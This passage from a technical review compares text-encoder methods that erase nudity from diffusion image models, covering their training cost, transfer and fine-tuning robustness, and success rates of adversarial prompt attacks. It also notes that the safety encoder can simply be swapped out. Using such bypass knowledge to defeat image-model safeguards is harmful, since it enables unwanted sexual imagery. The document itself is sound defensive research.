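DES, the other encoder method in the FLUX test, had an average ASR of 31.78% with NudeNet. Ahn and Jung, who introduced DES in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, report a much lower ASR of 9.47% after training each of FLUX.1's encoders with it. The two papers use different collections of prompts, so the difference doesn't show how much retraining lowers the ASR. The 9.47% also isn't a transfer result, since the encoders were trained for the model in which they were tested.

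### SafeText in five other models

Hu and colleagues tested SafeText on five models besides Stable Diffusion v1.4. The table gives the lowest and highest average reduction in exposed body parts across their seven sets of unsafe prompts. It also gives the range of LPIPS, which measures how much the images change, across their three sets of harmless prompts.

| Model | Reduction in exposed body parts | LPIPS, harmless prompts |
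|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 98.4–100% | 0.206–0.218 |
| SDXL | 90.2–97.3% | 0.293–0.319 |
| Dreamlike Photoreal v2.0 | 95.0–99.7% | 0.326–0.340 |
| LCM Dreamshaper v7 | 93.1–99.8% | 0.129–0.158 |
| Openjourney v4 | 90.6–97.0% | 0.260–0.282 |
| Juggernaut X v10 | 93.6–99.8% | 0.329–0.344 |

These results show that the method works in several models, but they are probably not evidence that an encoder trained for one model works in another. Hu and colleagues write that they applied SafeText to each model, and they define SafeText as fine-tuning the text encoder of a given model. They never describe moving the v1.4 encoder into another model. They probably trained a new encoder for each model, although they don't say so outright. They would have had to train at least one new encoder for SDXL, because v1.4 has no counterpart to SDXL's second encoder.

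SafeText's good result in LCM Dreamshaper therefore doesn't show that it transfers better than AdvUnlearn, which had an ASR of 61.27% in DreamShaper. SafeText's encoder was probably retrained for that test, while AdvUnlearn's was transferred, and the two tests also used different attacks and measures.

Transfer and retraining differ less for SafeText than for AdvUnlearn because SafeText's loss, like TEA's, doesn't use the denoiser. If two models contain exactly the same text encoder, training it for either one should give much the same result. If a developer has changed the encoder, retraining starts from the changed version, while swapping in an encoder trained for another model discards the changes.

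### Fine-tuning a model after erasure

DreamShaper and Protogen received the new encoder after their fine-tuning. Users may instead start with an erased model and fine-tune it on their own pictures. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether eleven erasure methods survive such fine-tuning on harmless data. AdvUnlearn was the only method tested that changes just the text encoder.

In the main test, they fine-tuned erased versions of Stable Diffusion v1.5 on about 5,000 captioned COCO images. They updated either the whole U-Net, only its cross-attention layers, or added LoRA matrices. They then measured the change Δh in a harmfulness score h and converted it to a robustness score:

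$$R=\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta h}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta h=\ln\frac{1-R}{R}.$$

R is 0.5 for a model whose harmfulness doesn't change. A higher R means the model became less harmful after fine-tuning, and a lower R means it became more harmful. The score h must run from 0 to 100, because if it ran from 0 to 1, R could only take values between 0.27 and 0.73, and many of the published values lie outside that range.

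| Part fine-tuned | AdvUnlearn, R | AdvUnlearn, Δh | ESD, R | ESD, Δh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole U-Net | 0.159 | +1.67 | 0.684 | −0.77 |
| Cross-attention layers | 0.120 | +1.99 | 0.657 | −0.65 |
| LoRA matrices | 0.087 | +2.35 | 0.950 | −2.94 |

AdvUnlearn had the lowest score of all eleven methods with LoRA and the second lowest with the other two kinds of fine-tuning. Alam and colleagues describe this as a severe collapse. But if they applied the formula as printed, the actual changes are small. AdvUnlearn's harmfulness was 10.6 before fine-tuning, so updating the whole U-Net raised it to about 12.3. On Ring-A-Bell prompts, the same fine-tuning raised harmfulness by 4.5 points.

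So most of the erasure seems to survive ordinary fine-tuning, but AdvUnlearn holds up worse than most other methods. The size of the effect on nudity is uncertain because the harmfulness score also covers violence, weapons and blood, and because it depends on NudeNet and LlavaGuard. When Alam and colleagues checked the combined detectors against the majority vote of three people on 250 images, the detectors wrongly flagged 12% of safe images in the nudity category and missed 10% of unsafe ones. Changes of two points are small compared with these error rates, although many of the errors may be the same before and after fine-tuning and so cancel out.

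They list only U-Net layers as fine-tuned, although their description of the LoRA test also mentions the text encoder. If the encoder stayed fixed, so did its vectors for nudity prompts, and the added harm must come from how the fine-tuned U-Net responds to them. Fine-tuning did improve the U-Net's use of the altered vectors. AdvUnlearn's CLIP score rose by 0.026, and its FID fell by 57 points (FID values in this test are much higher than in the 2024 paper). The U-Net may have recovered some of the erased meaning along with the image quality, but they didn't test this explanation.

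If that is what happens, restoring the AdvUnlearn encoder after fine-tuning wouldn't help, because fine-tuning didn't change it. Someone would have to train a new encoder against the fine-tuned U-Net. Alam and colleagues repeated the original erasure after fine-tuning for three other methods and recovered 60% to 86% of the earlier safety level, but they didn't try this with AdvUnlearn.

### Swapping the encoder out again

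Zhang and colleagues publish their trained encoders as a separate download, so users can easily add one to a compatible model. They can just as easily remove it by putting the original CLIP encoder back.

Developers usually share fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion with a text encoder included, so a user who loads a new version may replace the adversarially trained encoder without noticing. A company that runs the model on its own servers can prevent this by controlling which encoder it loads. When people have the model on their own computers, the plug-in encoder only works if they choose to keep it.

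## Training cost and cheaper ways to train the encoder

AdvUnlearn takes about 22 hours on one GPU to erase a single concept, and the inner attack accounts for most of that time. Three other methods, SafeText, DES and TEA, train the text encoder without searching for attack prompts. DES takes about 90 seconds and TEA about 5 seconds. In the tests so far, both resist adversarial prompts about as well as AdvUnlearn and do less damage to images generated from harmless prompts.

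### Where the 22 hours go

Zhang and colleagues timed AdvUnlearn on an NVIDIA RTX A6000. One iteration took 78.57 seconds with 30 attack steps and 12.13 seconds with one. Suppose that each attack step takes b seconds and the rest of the iteration takes a seconds. Then

$$a+30b=78.57,\qquad a+b=12.13 .$$

Subtracting gives 29b = 66.44, so each attack step takes about 2.3 seconds and the rest of the iteration takes about 9.8 seconds. The 30 attack steps take 69 seconds in total, or 87% of the iteration.

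| Attack steps per iteration | Seconds per iteration | Hours for 1,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.8 (estimate) | 2.7 |
| 1 | 12.13 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 32.7 (estimate) | 9.1 |
| 30 | 78.57 | 21.8 |

Two measurements can't test whether the cost is really linear, but it probably is, since every attack step repeats the same computation.

Zhang and colleagues write that a K-step attack typically makes training take nearly K times as long. The estimate here is lower for AdvUnlearn: 30 attack steps make it only about eight times slower than training with no attack, because the rest of the iteration also takes substantial compute. Each attack step compares two noise predictions, one from the copy and one from the original model. The update uses 13 predictions, three for the ESD loss and two for each of the five retain prompts.

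Some of the time may also go into making the noisy latents. If the algorithm makes a latent by partly denoising random noise, it has to run the U-Net many times before computing the loss. Zhang and colleagues report only the total time per iteration, so we can't tell how large this share is.

### Why a small encoder doesn't make the steps cheap

The text encoder has far fewer parameters than the U-Net, but each attack step still requires a forward pass through the U-Net to predict the noise and a backward pass to compute the gradient.

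Freezing the U-Net saves only about a third of the compute for its forward and backward passes. As a rule of thumb, the backward pass through a network takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. Half of the backward pass computes how the loss depends on each layer's input, and the other half computes how it depends on each layer's weights. A frozen U-Net needs only the first half.

Even that saving applies only to the update. The inner attack keeps all weights fixed whichever network is being trained, so an attack step should take as long in the U-Net version of AdvUnlearn as in the encoder version. Since the attack takes 87% of the time, training the encoder instead of the U-Net can't make an iteration much faster. It does save memory, because the Adam optimiser stores two extra numbers for every weight it trains.

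Zhang and colleagues also expected the smaller network to converge in fewer iterations. They still trained it for 1,000 iterations, as many as Gandikota and colleagues had used for ESD on the U-Net, and they don't compare how quickly the two networks converge.

A single training run takes 22 hours, which is not much compared with the 150,000 GPU-hours it took to train Stable Diffusion, almost 7,000 times as long. The time adds up when someone needs many runs. Each concept needs its own run, so the six encoders in the 2024 paper would take more than five days on one GPU. Repeating the comparison of four retain sets once would take another 87 hours and would still give only a rough idea of how much ASR varies between runs.

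### The one-step attack

The faster variant of AdvUnlearn replaces the 30 attack steps with one step of the fast gradient sign method. This method comes from image classification, where researchers also use it to make adversarial training cheaper. With δ₀ for the random starting prefix and c + δ for the concept's name with the prefix δ in front, the step is

$$\delta=\delta_0-\alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\,\ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta,c+\delta_0)\big).$$

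The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every number in the prefix moves by the same amount, α. If a prefix starts at (0.30, −0.20) and the gradient is (5, −0.01), a step with α = 0.001 gives (0.299, −0.199). Ordinary gradient descent would move the first number 500 times as far as the second.

Ignoring the size of the gradient makes sense if the attacker has only one step. Close to δ₀, the attack loss is approximately a straight-line function of the prefix:

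$$\ell_{\text{atk}}(\delta)\approx\ell_{\text{atk}}(\delta_0)+\sum_j g_j\,(\delta_j-\delta_{0,j}),$$

where g_j is the j-th entry of the gradient. If no number may move by more than α, the sum is smallest when each number moves the full distance α against the sign of its own g_j. The sign step is therefore the best possible attack under this approximation. Its weakness is that the true loss curves, so the best direction changes along the way. A 30-step attack can recompute it after each small move.

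The one-step variant cuts the time per iteration by 85%, but its ASR is 28.87% instead of 21.13%. These percentages correspond to 41 and 30 successful attacks on 142 prompts. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.289\times0.711}{142}+\frac{0.211\times0.789}{142}}\approx0.051 .$$

The difference of 7.7 percentage points is about 1.5 standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to 18 points, so sampling error could explain it. The longer attack is still more likely to help than not, and it might help a lot.

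Zhang and colleagues publish only the totals, but a prompt-by-prompt comparison could give a clearer answer, because both encoders were probably tested on the same 142 prompts. If the results differed on only 25 prompts, with 18 attacks succeeding only against the fast variant and 7 only against the full version, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the gap of 11. If they differed on 61 prompts, split 36 to 25, the same gap would mean little.

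The fast variant also has a slightly worse FID, 19.92 against 19.34, so the weaker attack doesn't seem to preserve image quality any better. For someone with a fixed amount of GPU time, it would be more useful to compare the two versions after the same number of hours of training. The fast variant could run about 6,500 iterations in the time the full version takes for 1,000, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

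### Training times across methods

Farashah and colleagues compare the training time of TEA with that of other erasure methods. The table shows these times alongside each method's average ASR on three sets of ready-made adversarial prompts for nudity. SAFREE, which needs no training, changes the prompt's vectors each time someone generates an image.

| Method | Training time | Time per image, relative to the original model | Average ASR |
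|---|---|---|---|
| SAFREE | None | About 1.5 | 55.58% |
| UCE | About 2 s | 1 | 43.36% |
| TEA | About 5 s | 1 | 1.14% |
| DES | About 90 s | 1 | 1.18% |
| GLoCE | About 120 s | About 1.2 | 3.10% |
| ESD | About 0.7 h | 1 | 32.62% |
| AdvUnlearn | About 15 h | 1 | 1.38% |

According to the reported times, AdvUnlearn takes 600 times as long to train as DES and more than 10,000 times as long as TEA. But the times may not come from the same hardware. Farashah and colleagues trained TEA on one A100, a faster GPU than the RTX A6000, and their table names no hardware for the other methods. Ahn and Jung, who developed DES, had already published the same 90-second figure for it, so it may not be a new measurement.

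The 15 hours for AdvUnlearn are plausible for a faster GPU, since they correspond to 54 seconds per iteration, about two thirds of the time on the RTX A6000. Different hardware might change the ratios between training times by a factor of two or three, which is far too little to change the order of AdvUnlearn, DES and TEA. Even the one-step variant, at 3.4 hours, would take more than 100 times as long as DES.

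These times cover only training. DES and TEA also need prompts about the concept, which someone must first collect or generate, while AdvUnlearn needs only the concept's name and a list of retain prompts. Testing can take longer than training. Ahn and Jung report no error bars because calculating them would take too much compute. Since DES trains in 90 seconds, most of that compute would presumably go to generating and attacking thousands of images.

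A long training run can still take less total time than a method that slows down every image. If the original model takes 4 seconds per image, SAFREE would add about 2 seconds to each one. That added time would equal AdvUnlearn's 15 hours of training after 27,000 images, which is a lot for one person but not for a popular website. It would equal DES's training time after only 45 images.

### Spreading the cost over many models

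If one encoder works as a plug-in for n models, the training time per model is 21.8/n hours, or about 2.2 hours for ten models. People who download a published encoder do not need to train one.

Reusing the encoder works well for models as similar as Stable Diffusion v1.4 and v1.5, where it kept nearly all of its effect. In DreamShaper, however, attacks still succeeded on 61% of prompts. Better protection there would require training a new encoder against DreamShaper's own U-Net, which would presumably take another 22 hours.

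A model can also hold only one encoder of each kind. Someone who wants to block both nudity and Van Gogh's style can't install two AdvUnlearn encoders, because the second would replace the first. They would need a new training run that erases both concepts.

Sharing a trained encoder between models matters much less when training takes seconds, because the owner of a fine-tuned model can run DES or TEA on that model's own encoder.

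### How the cheaper methods differ from AdvUnlearn

SafeText, DES and TEA all save time by computing the loss directly from the encoder's output. None of them runs the U-Net during training or changes a prompt to make it a stronger attack.

| Method | Prompts about the concept | Harmless prompts | What training does to concept prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | The concept's name, with a new attack prefix each time | 243 | Reverses their effect on the noise prediction |
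| SafeText | 30,000 | 30,000 | Moves their embeddings away from the original ones |
| DES | 6,911 | 6,911 | Moves their embeddings to chosen safe targets |
| TEA | 50 | 250 | Makes their vectors hard to tell from those of safe prompts |

The numbers are for erasing nudity. The methods that need less compute use many different sentences about the concept instead of an inner attack. This may have some of the same effect, because it trains the encoder on more than one way of asking for the concept.

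### SafeText: moving unsafe prompts away

Hu and colleagues fine-tune the encoder with one term for safe prompts and one for unsafe prompts. With T_φ₀ for the original encoder and T_φ for the trained one, SafeText minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{p\,\text{safe}}\left[\left\|T_\varphi(p)-T_{\varphi_0}(p)\right\|_2\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{p\,\text{unsafe}}\left[\left|\cos\big(T_\varphi(p),T_{\varphi_0}(p)\big)\right|\right].$$

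The term for safe prompts keeps their embeddings in place. The term for unsafe prompts is smallest when the new embedding is at a right angle to the old one. For example, if an unsafe prompt's embedding is (3, 4), moving it to (4, −3) reduces this term to zero. Moving it to (−3, −4) doesn't reduce the term, because the cosine is then −1 and its absolute value is still 1. Hu and colleagues found that right angles worked better than opposite directions. The weight λ is 0.2.

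They chose a different distance for each term after an experiment on the original model, in which they changed prompt embeddings by a fixed amount by either rotating or lengthening them. At a distance of 20, rotation removed 99.3% of the exposed body parts from images for unsafe prompts, while lengthening removed only 35.7%. Nudity thus depends mostly on the embedding's direction, which is all the cosine measures. Images for safe prompts changed a lot in both cases, so the term for safe prompts has to preserve both direction and length.

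The training prompts come from a collection of almost 8 million that users shared on Civitai, each with an unsafe level from 0 to 32. Hu and colleagues took safe prompts from levels 0 and 1 and unsafe ones from levels above 8, checked both groups with a text classifier, and trained for five passes through the data. They don't report the training time, but five passes with a batch size of 32 come to roughly 4,700 updates. That is more than AdvUnlearn's 1,000, but each update needs only the encoder.

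SafeText removed more exposed body parts than AdvUnlearn on all seven sets of unsafe prompts. The margin was 0.3 percentage points on Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion, where both methods removed about 99% or more. It was 5.9 points on SneakyPrompt and 10.6 points on the short captions of sexual images.

SafeText also changed harmless images much less than AdvUnlearn did. Hu and colleagues computed FID between the images of the original and the trained model on three sets of harmless prompts. SafeText scored between 28.4 and 32.4, and AdvUnlearn between 48.6 and 84.3. They attribute the difference to AdvUnlearn's ESD loss, which Gandikota and colleagues designed for the denoiser. That could well be part of the reason, but SafeText also trained on more than 100 times as many harmless prompts. Training an encoder with the ESD loss and all 30,000 of SafeText's harmless prompts would separate the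 two explanations.

The main gap in the evidence for SafeText is that none of the attacks used the gradients of the complete trained model, so we don't know how well it would resist white-box attacks such as UnlearnDiffAtk.

The loss is somewhat concerning because it restricts where an unsafe prompt's embedding can point without setting a specific target. In a high-dimensional space, a huge number of directions are at right angles to any given one. Most of them probably have nothing to do with nudity, but the loss doesn't exclude any that do.

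### DES: choosing a safe target

DES, which Ahn and Jung presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, gives each unsafe prompt a specific target. It first computes the original encoder's vectors for 6,911 unsafe prompts, 6,911 safe prompts and the word "nudity". For each unsafe vector u_i, it picks the safe vector s_i* with the lowest cosine similarity to it, then subtracts the direction of the "nudity" vector n:

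$$t_i=s_i^*-\alpha\frac{n}{\|n\|} .$$

The subtraction is necessary because even the chosen safe vectors had a positive similarity to "nudity". In a made-up example, the safe vector is (4, 3) and "nudity" points along (1, 0), so their cosine similarity is 0.8. Subtracting (1, 0) with α = 6 gives the target (−2, 3), whose similarity to "nudity" is about −0.55. The real vectors are much longer, and Ahn and Jung use α = 200. If α is too large, the target falls outside the region the denoiser was trained on, and image quality suffers.

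Training then combines three losses. A tilde marks a vector from the encoder under training, and B is the number of pairs in a batch. The unsafe loss moves each unsafe vector towards its target:

$$L_u=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big(1-\cos(\tilde u_i,t_i)\big).$$

The safe loss compares each safe vector with its original, once as it is and once with the nudity direction added:

$$L_s=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[\big(1-\cos(\tilde s_i,s_i)\big)+\Big(1-\cos\big(\tilde s_i+\alpha\tfrac{n}{\|n\|},\,s_i\big)\Big)\right].$$

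Adding the nudity direction to a vector changes its direction much more if the vector is unrelated to nudity than if it already points that way. The extra part of the safe loss is therefore larger for prompts that have little to do with nudity. Ahn and Jung intend this to protect clearly harmless prompts most strongly, while allowing more change for ambiguous ones, such as a prompt about swimwear.

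The remaining loss moves the vector for the word "nudity" towards the vector e₀ of an empty prompt:

$$L_n=1-\cos(\tilde n,e_0).$$

It defends against attacks like Ring-A-Bell, which extract a direction for nudity from an encoder and then search for text whose embedding points the same way. The total loss is λL_s + (1 − λ)(L_u + L_n), with λ = 0.3.

DES trains only on ordinary sentences, so it might not be expected to resist strings of odd tokens. Ahn and Jung compared the vectors of adversarial prompts with the "nudity" vector and found that the similarity went from positive to negative after training. The adversarial prompts were apparently close enough to ordinary unsafe prompts that training moved them too. This explains why ready-made adversarial prompts fail, but an attacker with access to the trained encoder can still search for text that training didn't move.

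On Stable Diffusion v1.5, DES had an average ASR of 0.52% on four sets of ready-made prompts, compared with 1.44% for AdvUnlearn. It also did less damage to harmless prompts, where the CLIP score fell from 26.46 on a 100-point scale for the original model to 25.52 with DES and 23.82 with AdvUnlearn.

Ahn and Jung also claim a large advantage on other unwanted content, such as violence and self-harm, with an average ASR of 1.88% against 5.13% for AdvUnlearn. The comparison looks unfair because they trained DES on 8,931 additional pairs about violence and illegal acts, while AdvUnlearn's encoder was apparently not trained to block violence. Its FID and CLIP score in that table are identical to those of AdvUnlearn's nudity encoder. It still reduced the share of violence prompts with a flagged image from 41.93% to 9.26%, which suggests that the nudity encoder changes much more than nudity.

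The evidence on how well DES erases painting styles is mixed. Ahn and Jung report that DES has an ASR of 2% for Van Gogh under UnlearnDiffAtk, the same as AdvUnlearn. But when Farashah and colleagues erased Van Gogh with several methods, DES hardly changed the images for prompts that named him. The LPIPS distance from the original images was 0.16 for DES and 0.40 for both AdvUnlearn and TEA. The two groups may have used different training prompts or settings.

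### TEA: training against a discriminator

TEA needs much less data. Farashah and colleagues had a language model write 50 prompts that describe nudity and five safe versions of each, which they call anchors. One anchor for "topless woman in garden" puts the woman in a floral summer dress.

TEA trains a second, very small network alongside the encoder. This network, called the discriminator, looks at the vector of a single token and estimates the probability D(h) that it comes from a concept prompt. Write h_t for the vectors of a concept prompt with T tokens and k_t for those of an anchor with T′ tokens. The discriminator learns to tell them apart by minimising

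$$L_D=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log D(h_t)-\frac1{T'}\sum_{t=1}^{T'}\log\big(1-D(k_t)\big).$$

The encoder learns to make concept prompts look safe to the discriminator, and to keep each anchor vector close to its value k_t⁰ in the original encoder:

$$L_{\text{enc}}=-\frac{\lambda_{\text{adv}}}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\big(1-D(h_t)\big)+\frac{\lambda_{\text{pres}}}{T'}\sum_{t=1}^{T'}\big(1-\cos(k_t,k_t^0)\big).$$

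If the discriminator gives a token of a nude prompt a probability of 0.9, the encoder's loss for that token is −log 0.1, or 2.30, before weighting. If training moves the token's vector so that the discriminator can't classify it better than chance, the probability is 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.69. Training alternates between the two networks, so after each encoder update, the discriminator is trained to detect any remaining difference.

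The discriminator always receives anchor vectors from the current encoder. When Farashah and colleagues used fixed vectors from the original encoder instead, the discriminator soon became so accurate that its gradients no longer helped the encoder improve.

With 250 pairs, a batch size of 32 and two passes through the data, TEA updates the encoder only about 16 times, while AdvUnlearn makes 1,000 updates and 30,000 attack steps. TEA can finish in about 5 seconds because it makes so few updates and trains without the U-Net.

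The exact wording of the anchors matters little. Farashah and colleagues repeated the training with anchors that leave out the nudity without adding clothes, such as "woman standing at the beach". The average ASR rose from 1.14% to 2.50%, and the CLIP score stayed the same. Some of these shorter anchors are ambiguous, such as one describing a woman taking a bath, who may well be undressed.

### Two meanings of "adversarial"

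TEA and AdvUnlearn both describe their training as adversarial, but they use different opponents. In AdvUnlearn, an attacker changes the prompt until the current model generates the concept again. The attacker needs the U-Net to judge whether a change helps, which makes the attack slow. The defender then trains on an input that nearly defeated the model.

TEA trains the encoder against a classifier whose only task is to recognise concept prompts by their vectors. The classifier never changes a prompt or checks what the denoiser would generate, and the encoder trains on the same 50 concept prompts throughout. This kind of training comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones.

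Therefore, only AdvUnlearn does adversarial training in the sense of Mądry and colleagues. TEA's robustness to adversarial prompts has to come from generalisation. If the encoder learns to remove the difference between nude and clothed scenes in general, it may also do so for prompts outside its training data.

### The scores on ready-made prompts

On three sets of ready-made nudity prompts, AdvUnlearn, DES and TEA have almost the same average ASR.

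| Method | MMA-Diffusion | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | Average ASR | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 93.20% | 98.13% | 86.40% | 92.58% | 31.45 |
| AdvUnlearn | 2.10% | 0.93% | 1.10% | 1.38% | 29.17 |
| DES | 1.50% | 0.93% | 1.10% | 1.18% | 30.48 |
| TEA | 1.20% | 0.00% | 2.21% | 1.14% | 30.72 |

The percentages are consistent with sets of 1,000, 107 and 272 prompts. Of these 1,379 prompts, 25 succeeded against AdvUnlearn, 19 against DES and 18 against TEA. The gap between AdvUnlearn and TEA is about one standard error, so the results don't support ranking the methods. Changing TEA's settings made a larger difference than this gap. When Farashah and colleagues varied the two weights in its loss, its average ASR ranged from 0.41% to 4.96%.

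The AdvUnlearn figures may not come from the same test. The figures for AdvUnlearn, GLoCE and SalUn all match, to two decimals, those Ahn and Jung had already published for Stable Diffusion v1.5. Farashah and colleagues probably took them from there, although their table is for v1.4. The two models are similar enough that this is unlikely to change the overall comparison.

The difference in CLIP score is clearer. AdvUnlearn loses 2.28 points, DES 0.97 and TEA 0.73, and Ahn and Jung found a similar gap between DES and AdvUnlearn. The faster methods also cause some harm, but AdvUnlearn's extra hours of training bring no visible advantage in robustness or image quality in these results.

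Ready-made prompts are a weak test of the inner attack, though. The inner attack is meant to prepare the encoder for someone who searches for prompts that defeat the trained model, and these prompts did not come from such a search.

### Is the inner attack needed?

White-box tests are more relevant. Ahn and Jung ran four white-box attacks on versions of Stable Diffusion v1.5 with nudity erased. One of these versions used Safe-CLIP, another method that fine-tunes the text encoder without searching for attack prompts.

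| Attack | Original model | ESD | Safe-CLIP | AdvUnlearn | DES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 95.78% | 60.56% | 77.46% | 19.72% | 18.31% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 73.93% | 8.50% | 17.27% | 2.73% | 1.82% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 98.13% | 26.17% | 51.58% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| CCE | 35.13% | 18.12% | 18.52% | 6.15% | 5.76% |

UnlearnDiffAtk gives the most useful comparison. Its percentages correspond to 28 successes out of 142 against AdvUnlearn and 26 out of 142 against DES. The DES encoder, trained without attack prompts, therefore did as well as the AdvUnlearn encoder, which was trained on a new attack prompt at each of 1,000 updates. However, the sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 points in favour of DES to 8 points in favour of AdvUnlearn.

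Other results support this. HiRM, which trains only the encoder's first block and also has no inner attack, had an ASR of 19.01% in the HiRM paper's UnlearnDiffAtk test. Farashah and colleagues report that TEA had the lowest ASR of the methods they compared under white-box versions of UnlearnDiffAtk, MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell. In their test on ten erased celebrities, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on two to three of 50 images against each of TEA, DES and AdvUnlearn.

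Even the white-box versions of MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell add little, because they try to match embeddings that training has already made harmless. ESD's results on both are the same as with ready-made prompts, which makes sense because ESD leaves the encoder unchanged, so these attacks have nothing new to search.

CCE should be the hardest test for an encoder, since it was the strongest attack on AdvUnlearn in the 2024 paper, with an ASR of 39.44% for nudity. In Ahn and Jung's version, it succeeded only 6.15% of the time against AdvUnlearn, but also only 35.13% of the time against the undefended original model. An attack that usually fails on an undefended model is a weak test of a defended one, so it is still unknown whether DES or TEA would withstand CCE at full strength. The inner attack would be most likely to help against CCE, because both search over learned vectors.

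DES did slightly worse than AdvUnlearn in one white-box test, with an ASR of 26.23% compared with 22.95%. Ahn and Jung ran the test on a version of Stable Diffusion that fills in a masked part of an existing picture, and let the attacker change both the text and the picture. The percentages fit a test set of 61 images, so the difference would be only two images. The detector had already flagged eight of the original pictures.

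An encoder trained without an inner attack can therefore match AdvUnlearn's robustness to nudity prompts when attackers type real words. Safe-CLIP also omits the attack but has an ASR of 77.46%, so the loss and training prompts must also be well chosen.

The inner attack may still be useful in AdvUnlearn. Without it, AdvUnlearn would erase only the concept's name, while DES trains on thousands of sentences about nudity and TEA on 50. The attack may be a slow way to supply this variety. If so, AdvUnlearn could replace the learned prefixes with the unsafe prompts from DES and keep the rest of its loss. Based on the estimate from Zhang and colleagues' timings, this would take less than three hours on an RTX A6000. Testing the resulting encoder with UnlearnDiffAtk and CCE would show whether the inner attack adds anything that varied prompts don't.
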